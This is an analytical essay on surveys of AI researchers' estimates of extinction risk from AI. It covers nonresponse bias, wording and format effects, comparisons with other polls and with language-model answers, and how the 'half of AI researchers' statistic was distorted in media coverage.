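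Her strongest evidence comes from the same question. Some respondents said they had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn the world about AI, and most had probably never heard of AI Impacts. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

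This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5 percent figure, but it doesn't rule out nonresponse bias. Among researchers who have hardly thought about the subject, those who reply may differ from those who delete the email. Unconcerned researchers who regard such surveys as propaganda would be missing from this subgroup too.

A few people do decline the survey because of their opinions about AI. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent what they expected the research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace says this could suggest that something like 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks that is too high, and 12 people are too few to establish much either way. If the 10 percent figure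 held for 2023, these people would make up 8.5 percent of everyone invited. Counting them all as unworried would lower a share of 50 percent to about 46 percent. The median would move to about the 45th percentile of the answers given, which is still 5 percent.

In 2023, AI Impacts looked up details of many non-respondents, which makes it possible to measure some differences between them and the people who replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only around a tenth of invitees. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond (84 percent of the average rate) and had higher median figures for extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for that would make the survey's results more alarming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that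 most groups responded at similar rates. This check can only cover things like sex, country and employer, not non-respondents' opinions of AI risk.

Some critics expect the opposite bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on the risk figures would be hard to predict, because optimism and worry about AI often go together. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

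In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which reports the 2023 results, one participant replied to a critic that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the absolute figures. That seems right, because if worried people are over-represented, they affect the answers to every question, and the survey can still show which risks concern researchers most. Comparisons between years are less reliable, because the bias may change when the response rate falls by a third.

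Grace's checks mostly support the statement that the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance of something like extinction. That support is strong because so many answers near the middle of the distribution are 5 percent that a modest bias doesn't move the median. The popular claim that half of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance is more sensitive to bias, because any bias directly affects the share, which was only just at half. Allowing for a bias too small to change the median could still reduce the share to four in ten.

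### Whether these authors are the right people to ask

The survey covers people who publish at six venues, and critics often complain that they are experts in machine learning but not in its effects on society. In one online discussion, a defender of the survey agreed that "expert" did not imply expertise about risk, and pointed out that few respondents had thought at length about long-term impacts, a fact emphasized in the paper.

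The leading AI companies, whose researchers are closest to the most advanced systems, have published less and less at these venues in recent years. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts therefore thinks these researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. The survey cannot show how including more of them would change the figures. When Grace compared groups in 2023, respondents from industry and from universities both had a median of at least 5 percent.

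Grace also replies to several suspicions about the survey's quality. Some critics call it small, but the 2023 edition was, as far as AI Impacts could tell, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Others suspect that it was too poor for an academic journal, but the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the 2016 paper and has since published the one on 2023. Some also suspect that AI Impacts biases its questions to please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to pay respondents about $100,000 to reduce bias and then add bias to please donors. Readers can also check the questions and recalculate the shares themselves, since AI Impacts publishes the questions and has put the anonymised 2022 answers online.

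### Guesses about a distant future

A more basic objection is that nobody has a technical basis for predicting what machines that don't exist yet will do to humanity, so a survey of such predictions only combines thousands of guesses. Grace largely accepts the premise. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

She still thinks the guesses are worth collecting. The survey shows that some AI researchers are worried about extinction, contrary to the common claim that nobody who works in AI is. If that claim were true, the public could reasonably relax. The survey refutes it even if every forecast in it is worthless, because the claim is only about what researchers believe. A median of 3 percent would have refuted it nearly as well.

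Her other reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is relying on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never states that guess. She would prefer good quantitative models where they exist, but otherwise she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. That claim is more open to dispute, since most respondents say they have given the subject little or moderate thought, and it is unclear how much knowing how to train a neural network helps someone foresee what such networks will do to society.

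### The weaknesses Grace concedes

Grace calls the quality of the survey's methods "exceptionally high" but lists three limitations. One is that respondents give different answers when the survey asks similar things in different ways, and disagree so widely with one another that most of them must be badly wrong. She points out that the group's combined judgement may still be good, because individual errors can cancel out. But they cancel only if they fall on both sides of the truth, which nobody can check here.

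It is also not entirely clear what respondents have in mind. AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects, even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5 or 10 percent is for literal extinction. Grace says there is some evidence that the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction and, in her experience, AI researchers commonly worry more about other things. The 2024 answers to a separate question about the next thirty years fit her impression. According to Portfolio, 83 percent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

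She maintains that none of the limitations affects the survey's findings about "extinction or similar", which is true as long as "or similar" is kept. She agrees that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind. Someone who hears it may picture an engineered virus, whereas "disempowerment" could also cover a world where machines make all the important decisions and people cannot regain control of them.

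The last is non-response bias, which Grace thinks is too small to affect the results substantially but hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes. If a larger payment brought in many researchers who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and their answers matched the others', the case for the figures would be much stronger. If they were less worried, AI Impacts could estimate how much too high the published figures were.

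## How wording, answer format and choice of respondents change the figure

Even if every researcher on AI Impacts' mailing list had replied, the figures would still depend on how AI Impacts phrased its questions. Small changes in wording or answer format can change a doom figure substantially. Other organisations have asked other groups about similar dangers and got figures from 3 percent to about 50 percent, but these results don't all measure the same quantity.

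### A narrower question with a higher answer

In 2022, the median answer was 5 percent for the general wording and 10 percent for the control wording, which covers only the cases where humans fail to control AI.

No single person could coherently give both answers. Every catastrophe that counts under the control wording also counts under the general one, which takes in other cases as well, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to make a plague. So:

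P(catastrophe from AI) = P(catastrophe from loss of control) + P(catastrophe from AI in any other way)

The probability of the other cases can't be negative, so the general probability can't be lower than the control one. Someone who answered 5 percent to the general question and 10 percent to the control question would be giving the other cases a probability of minus 5 percent.

AI Impacts showed each wording to a different random group, so nobody answered both questions. Suppose five people answer the general question with 0, 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent, and another five answer the control question with 0, 1, 10, 10 and 30 percent. The medians are 5 and 10 percent, yet all ten people may have consistent views. The second group happens to include one more person who says 10.

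Grace offered two explanations when she published the 2022 results. One was noise, meaning chance differences between the groups. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. In the best-known demonstration, from 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people rated her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may work the same way, because it gives respondents a story that they would have to think of themselves if asked about "future AI advances".

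The 2023 results make luck a less likely explanation, because the medians were again 5 percent for the general wording and 10 percent for the control wording, with several times as many respondents. However, the effect of the wording is smaller than the doubled median suggests. Across that year's questions, the share of respondents who answered ten percent or more ranged from 38 to 51 percent. Only the control wording had a median of 10 percent, so the 51 percent, just over half, must belong to it. The general wording's share was between 38 and 50 percent, so the two shares differed by 1 to 13 percentage points.

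Critics quoted by Scientific American object more broadly that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts can't test this by comparing its own wordings, since all of them mention extinction. The objection is plausible for respondents who had never considered extinction, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out what researchers think about it without mentioning it.

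### Every task, or every job

Wording has a much larger effect on the survey's dates. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, the date reported in headlines such as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts, the combined forecast from 774 answers gave a 50 percent chance of that by 2116. A year earlier the date had been 2164.

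The 69-year gap is odd, because high-level machine intelligence covers every task, and jobs consist of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, it is hard to see why surgery wouldn't be automatable. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so slow adoption by hospitals or resistance from unions shouldn't explain the gap.

The paper on the 2023 survey says its authors don't know what explains the gap between the answers about tasks and those about labour, but it notes that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the labour question had first estimated dates for several occupations, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles.

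The date when a researcher expects machines to surpass people affects any doom figure with a deadline. Someone who expects this around 2047 has half a century before 2100 in which things could go wrong, while for someone who expects it around 2116, most of the danger comes after 2100. The same researcher could perhaps give either date, depending on whether the previous question was about tasks or jobs.

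### One in twenty, or one in twenty million

The answer format also affects forecasts. For its questions about dates, AI Impacts asks half of respondents for the year by which the chance of an event will reach a given level, and the other half for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Both formats describe the same curve, but since 2016 AI Impacts has found that people's forecasts are later when they give a probability than when they give a year.

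The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect in a survey of the public. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute published *Forecasting existential risk*, a report on a long forecasting tournament between subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute also surveyed members of the public, some of whom first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million.

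In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that AI researchers' 5 percent stands for a much smaller probability in the same way. She argues that a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001 percent, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. If 5 percent meant less than 1, it is also unclear what the many answers of 10 or 50 percent would mean. And if those higher answers were sincere, it would be strange for hardly anyone to sincerely believe something near 5. She does think that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely change the mean.

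She also notes that, to her knowledge, nobody has observed the effect again, and that the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. Finally, if thinking about rare events made people lower their estimates that much, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower figures than the rest, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

Her strongest arguments are about the distribution. Her last is weaker, since some people think a lot about AI risk because they already consider it high. Neither format is neutral. The lightning example suggests that the answer should be tiny, while asking for a percentage makes 1 feel like the smallest answer above zero. Karger's respondents got the examples and the unusual format together, so we can't tell from their answers which made the difference. AI Impacts could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving the "1 in X"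 version to a random group of researchers.

A list of ranges can push answers upwards. In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience of a public lecture at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results. The survey used AI Impacts' general wording, but people answered by choosing one of seven ranges, each with a description. The range from 20 to 40 percent was described as "possible but unlikely". People who thought of extinction in those words, and had never put a number on it, could have chosen that range for its description, although its figures are four to eight times the median researcher's 5 percent. The middle option was 40 to 60 percent, or "roughly a coin flip", and unsure people often choose the middle of a scale.

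Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answer is therefore a conditional probability, and anyone who expects governments to step in should give a higher figure with the assumption than without it. Since everyone at the lecture got the same ranges and the same assumption, there is no way to tell how much either affected the answers.

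### Who is in the room

Before the Harvard lecture began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was about 50 percent. These figures are probably so high mainly because of the audience. Soares was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both before and after. Most were not academics, and 13 were retired.

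One question in the same survey helps show how unusual the lecture audience was. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using the wording of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Before anyone had spoken, 93 percent of the audience agreed. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in 2024, as had 70 percent of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 poll. The wording was identical each time, so it can't explain the difference, but AI advanced a lot between those polls and the lecture, which may explain part of it.

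The timing of the question also mattered. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to the 60 to 80 percent range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Another high figure comes from a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk. They gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". People who make a career of reducing a danger have probably concluded that it is large. The question also didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that wiped out humanity would count. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that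 disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures look much lower. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked its panel of AI experts in May and June how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Changing only the assumed pace of AI progress up to 2030 raised the median estimate fivefold, from 2 percent for slow progress to 10 percent for rapid progress. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

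How severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe can affect the estimate more than the scenario the question assumes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts estimated at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent even with rapid progress.

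The two panels defined "catastrophe" very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. For Saeri and colleagues, one million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough. That financial threshold is not so far from present experience, since the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025 alone. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, which high answers pull upwards, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions could move individual risks across the 10 percent line.

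| Who answered | The event | Deadline and condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 machine-learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 89 people at a Harvard lecture, March 2026 | The same | No deadline; AI companies largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% range |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
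| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100; slow or rapid progress to 2030 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Within five years; no new precautions | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

One person could agree with most of the figures in this table. She might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI ever destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, a 2 percent chance that it kills a tenth of humanity this century if progress is slow, and a 15 percent chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks do $100 billion of damage by 2030. The lecture audience and the summit attendees disagree with her, but their figures don't contradict the survey of researchers, because each figure reflects only the views of the group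 that gave it.

A single figure from a survey can hide differences between groups of respondents. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament estimated a roughly 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 percent. Medians also leave out people who will not give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, said 60 to 80 percent, others considered the risk low, and a third group thought that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

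### A main worry is not a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict AI Impacts more sharply than any other survey. Of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed, only about 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" of other surveys, and wanted to learn whether the few powerful voices that dominate the public debate speak for the profession.

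Someone can think AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and still name misinformation as her main concern, because she sees misinformation every day and expects more of it next year. A question about the main concern allows one answer per person, so each person who picks another worry lowers extinction's share. The 3 percent figure therefore reflects researchers' priorities and gives very little information about how likely they think extinction is. The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) omits this distinction, although the article explains that people can take catastrophic risk seriously and still rank it well below misinformation.

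Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents in the United States were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Comparing this with the 3 percent would be the opposite mistake, and just as easy to make. The public would look about 24 times as worried as the researchers, but Quinnipiac's respondents could be concerned about any number of things.

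A small survey by Cybernews, a news site that covers online security, shows how different questions put to the same people can give very different impressions of what AI researchers think. Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 20.4 percent saw AI systems pursuing unintended goals as the biggest risk of the next ten years, behind misuse by people (37.9 percent) and effects on society such as concentrated power (28.2 percent). Yet more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nearly two-thirds called it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost half expected AI's long-term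 effect on humanity to be good.

This is very probably also the survey behind a claim published in November. Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, a Digital Journal article, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". The dates fit, and in the Cybernews survey 39.2 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and 15.7 percent wanted a temporary suspension, a total of 54.9 percent. Another 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace.

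"Stopping" is stronger than a temporary suspension. The percentages match 56 of the 102 people who answered the question, which is a narrow majority. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, chance could move the result by about ten points either way, so the true share could be below half. Playtech says the survey does not represent a consensus of the field. The respondents also answered only weeks after Coxon's resignation post.

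O'Donovan and colleagues' sample was about forty times as large, but they seem to have asked a different question about pace. Tech Brew (2025), in an article that appears to describe their survey, reported that about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent supported it. Someone who opposes maximum speed may be content with the current pace, so we can't tell from the two results whether support for slowing down has grown.

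### Asking the machines

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent the general version of AI Impacts' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. He asked it five times at each reasoning setting a model offered, and also asked for a 90 percent interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

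The median answer was 10.0 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88 percent of the models' answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but widened the interval, mostly by raising its upper end.

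Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements and likely echo published expert polls and other training data, as well as the choices developers make when they shape a model's behaviour. It would therefore be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts who agree on 10 percent. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it the same, and that text probably includes the published surveys and the articles about them. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk notes that others may have relied on them without mentioning it. The researchers' median for that question was 5 percent, so the models didn't simply repeat it. Ten percent is the figure in the popular claim about half of AI researchers, though Kauk's data can't show whether the models took it from there.

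He used a single English prompt, so different wording might change the models' figure as it changes people's. He suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published figures. Until someone does that, a person who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) may well get a blend of the polls and articles she could have read herself, and a narrow range of answers that makes human experts seem to agree far more than they do.

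## How a 2022 survey became "half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see a ten percent chance of human extinction came from people outside AI Impacts. They put it together from two different survey questions in the spring of 2023, about seven months after the results came out.

### The questions behind the slogan

AI Impacts published its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* on 3 August 2022, with results for three questions about catastrophe. The question with the most answers asked how likely the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence was to be extremely bad. Mathias Sundin counted 559 answers to it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a rebuttal for the news site Warp News. Of these respondents, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10 percent or more.

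Smaller random groups each saw one of the two extinction-or-disempowerment questions. The general wording, about any future advances in AI, got 149 answers with a median of 5 percent. The median is the 75th answer in order of size, so at most 74 people, fewer than half, can have answered 10 percent or more.

The version of the question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" got 162 answers, with a median of 10 percent. At least half of any group is at or above its median, so a reader of AI Impacts' page could infer that "half gave ten percent or more" without seeing the individual answers. Sundin counted 81 such answers, exactly half.

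His count and the published median are slightly inconsistent. With 162 answers, the median lies midway between the 81st and the 82nd. If exactly 81 people answered ten or more, the 81st answer from the bottom was below ten, so the median should be a little below ten. AI Impacts discarded some illogical answers, so the two figures may come from slightly different data. Either way, if two or three people had typed 5 instead of 10, the median would have been about 5 and fewer than half would have answered ten or more.

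Some doubts about the survey were raised as soon as its results came out. When Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, shared Grace's summary on a discussion forum on 4 August, a researcher who had worked on a similar survey in 2019 asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo had attracted people who were already worried. Stein-Perlman, who had helped to analyse the data, replied that he had no figures on this and couldn't think of a good way to get them. Grace's summary also mentioned that the 2019 survey had found 2 percent on a similar question. None of the versions below includes the doubt or the 2 percent.

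### March 2023

The number reached a wide audience through Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media and, more recently, of AI. On 9 March 2023 they presented *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023) to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. According to the notes to the podcast version, *The AI Dilemma*, they also showed their slides to the heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York and Washington.

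Harris introduced the number as "a stat that took me by surprise". He said half of AI researchers believe there is at least a ten percent chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He immediately repeated the claim for effect, but in the transcript the second version doesn't mention extinction.

The phrase about control shows he was using the control wording, and his "50%" is a correct reading of its median. But he called the respondents "AI researchers" and left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Sundin quotes almost the same sentence from Harris's website. The number had little to do with the rest of the talk. A little later Raskin described a self-improving AI that kills everyone and said that, although the concern was real, it was "not what we're here to talk about".

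Two weeks after the talk, on 24 March, Harris and Raskin published a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) restored the disempowerment clause in brackets and linked to AI Impacts' page. It was more accurate than the talk on this point.

They were less accurate about who had answered. They wrote of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and then of "half of those surveyed". The survey had 738 respondents, but the half comes from the 162 who answered the control wording. Since AI Impacts assigned that question at random, half is a fair estimate for all 738. Readers will have pictured some 370 worried experts, though, when the survey had found 81. It was also wrong to place the respondents "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies",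 since AI Impacts had contacted conference authors regardless of employer.

The three authors also left out the words about control and attributed the danger to "future A.I. systems". Their sentence therefore describes the general wording, for which the median was 5 percent and "half" is false.

The most faithful version of the statistic that spring came from Lester Holt, the anchor of NBC Nightly News, when Raskin and Harris gave the program an interview about four months after the launch of ChatGPT. Holt told viewers that Raskin was pointing to a survey in which "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a ten percent chance that AI could "eventually result in an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This is the 48 percent result. Holt kept "nearly", kept extinction as an example instead of the whole outcome, and changed "in the long run" to "eventually", but he omitted the assumption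 that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Within one month, the same two campaigners had used the control wording in a talk and the extremely-bad-outcome question on television, and most people who heard both would have taken them for one finding.

Even at the time, journalists could cover the essay without repeating the number. *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune report published the same day as the essay, quotes it at length but leaves out the survey.

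### April and May 2023

On 25 April, Time published *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* by the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Tegmark (2023) wrote that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". The claim no longer included the disempowerment clause or the words about control. Later in the article, he wrote "half of all AI researchers" and referred to the survey only with a link.

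Futurism, a technology news site, quoted Tegmark's sentence word for word. An online bibliography's abstract of his essay omits the survey and refers to researchers who "acknowledge" a probability of ten percent or more, a verb that presents their opinion as fact.

A column in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, described the survey slightly more accurately than the New York Times essay it quoted. The columnist kept the essay's disempowerment clause but described the respondents as "700 AI academics and researchers", leaving out the essay's word "top" and its false claim about the leading companies.

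Headline writers went further than Tegmark. In April, BroBible covered Harris and Raskin's talk under the title *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, which leaves out the ten percent. Readers will probably think this means that half of the profession expects extinction, a much stronger claim than anything in the survey. But read literally, the title is too weak. Only a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero, so about three-quarters believed that AI could cause one.

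BroBible put this beside a result from another survey, in which 36 percent of AI scientists thought AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, had reported the same result in Fortune as the view of a third of researchers, citing a new Stanford report. Together, the two figures seem to show that more researchers believe in extinction than in a nuclear-level catastrophe, which makes no sense because extinction is worse. The contradiction arises because the "half" figure was given without its threshold, the minimum probability of extinction a researcher had to give to be counted.

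By 1 May the claim had reached conservative talk radio. Medlock Post's *Will AI make humans EXTINCT?* (2023) reproduces a summary of that day's programme, in which the presenter Glenn Beck pointed to a "new, harrowing study" that was by then nine months old. In the summary, humans go extinct "because we cannot control AI". This takes the inability to control AI for granted, whereas the survey had asked for the probability of a catastrophe caused by such an inability.

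AI Impacts kept a list of places that had cited its survey. When it updated the survey page on 26 May, the list had ten entries, nine of them from 2023. Five of those nine were in the New York Times, and the others included Vox, The Economist, Bloomberg and Politico. The updated page also has a note under the medians for the extremely-bad-outcome question, explaining that at least half of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, which is the claim about "half" that the survey's largest question supports.

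### From the survey to the insiders

The next edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, replaced the single figure of half with a range of 38 to 51 percent. A range is hard to fit in a headline, and many reporters used other figures. In January 2024 Semafor wrote that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, and then that nearly 58 percent "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". These are probably the same finding. The second version omits the threshold, as BroBible's title did, and "agreed" makes it sound as though respondents had endorsed a statement instead of estimating a probability.

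Campaigners have since relied more on estimates from named people. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page of them, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80 percent. Tristan Harris's emphasis seems to have shifted as well. The introduction to The Singju Post's transcript of a November 2025 interview with him, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes* (2025), is about "a tiny group of CEOs who privately accept serious extinction risks". In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a podcast conversation about the documentary *The AI Doc*, he and Sam Harris (no relation) discuss why such executives seem indifferent to the danger.

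The ten percent figure returned in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger gave his estimate. In 2022 it had been a threshold for sorting survey respondents, but now it was Hubinger's own probability. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether there was "really a 10% chance" without mentioning whose estimate it was. Coxon had written that "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That resembles the claim about half of AI researchers, but it gives no proportion, and he cited no survey for it.

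The same month, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gave Indian readers two more ten percent figures. One was Hinton's figure for the chance of AI killing all humans, and the other came from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. NDTV explained what the study counted as a catastrophe, but turned its results for 18 separate risks into a single ten percent chance.

Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. It did not report that he had quoted any figure.

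### The versions side by side

The table sets the main versions against the five questions that a complete doom figure answers.

| Version | Who answered | What event | By when | On what condition | How the answers became one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, extremely-bad-outcome question, August 2022 | 559 respondents | Extremely bad effect, "e.g. human extinction" | In the long run | High-level machine intelligence exists | 48% gave 10% or more |
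| AI Impacts, control wording, August 2022 | 162 respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment from inability to control AI | No deadline | None | Median 10% |
| Harris and Raskin, 9 March 2023 | "AI researchers" | Extinction from inability to control AI | No deadline | None | Half gave 10% or more |
| NBC Nightly News, March 2023 | AI researchers in "a recent survey" | Extremely bad outcome "like human extinction" | "Eventually" | None | "Nearly half" gave 10% or more |
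| Harari and colleagues, 24 March 2023 | "Over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI | No deadline | None | Half gave 10% or more |
| Tegmark, 25 April 2023 | "AI researchers", then "all AI researchers" | Extinction | No deadline | None | Half gave 10% or more |
| BroBible, title, April 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction | No deadline | None | Half; threshold missing |
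| Medlock Post, 1 May 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction "because we cannot control AI" | No deadline | None | Half gave 10% or more |
| Semafor, on the 2023 edition, January 2024 | "More than 2,700 researchers" | "Catastrophic consequences" | No deadline | None | Nearly 58%; threshold missing |

The deadline and condition columns are mostly empty, but people who copied the control wording aren't at fault, since AI Impacts included neither in it. The errors are in the columns for the people and the event.

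In Best's terms, going from respondents to "AI researchers" is a generalisation, though a smaller one than applying Kinsey's figure for the men in his sample to everybody. AI Impacts invited its respondents by a fixed rule, and newspapers ordinarily shorten such a result to "half of AI researchers". Tegmark's "all" is harder to excuse, because about 83 percent of the people invited didn't reply.

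Dropping the disempowerment clause is a transformation, since it changes what the number measures, and it could alter the figure more than any other change in the table. Many respondents gave exactly ten percent for extinction and disempowerment together. If one of them meant nine points for extinction and one for a world in which people survive but machines rule, she no longer belongs in the half. The survey didn't ask about the two parts separately, so the share who put literal extinction at ten percent or more is unknown. It can't be higher than the published share, and given Grace's impression that researchers worry more about outcomes short of extinction, it is probably a good deal lower.

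BroBible's initial omission of the ten percent threshold is also a transformation, and it changes the meaning even more, but the article does give the figure in its fifth paragraph.

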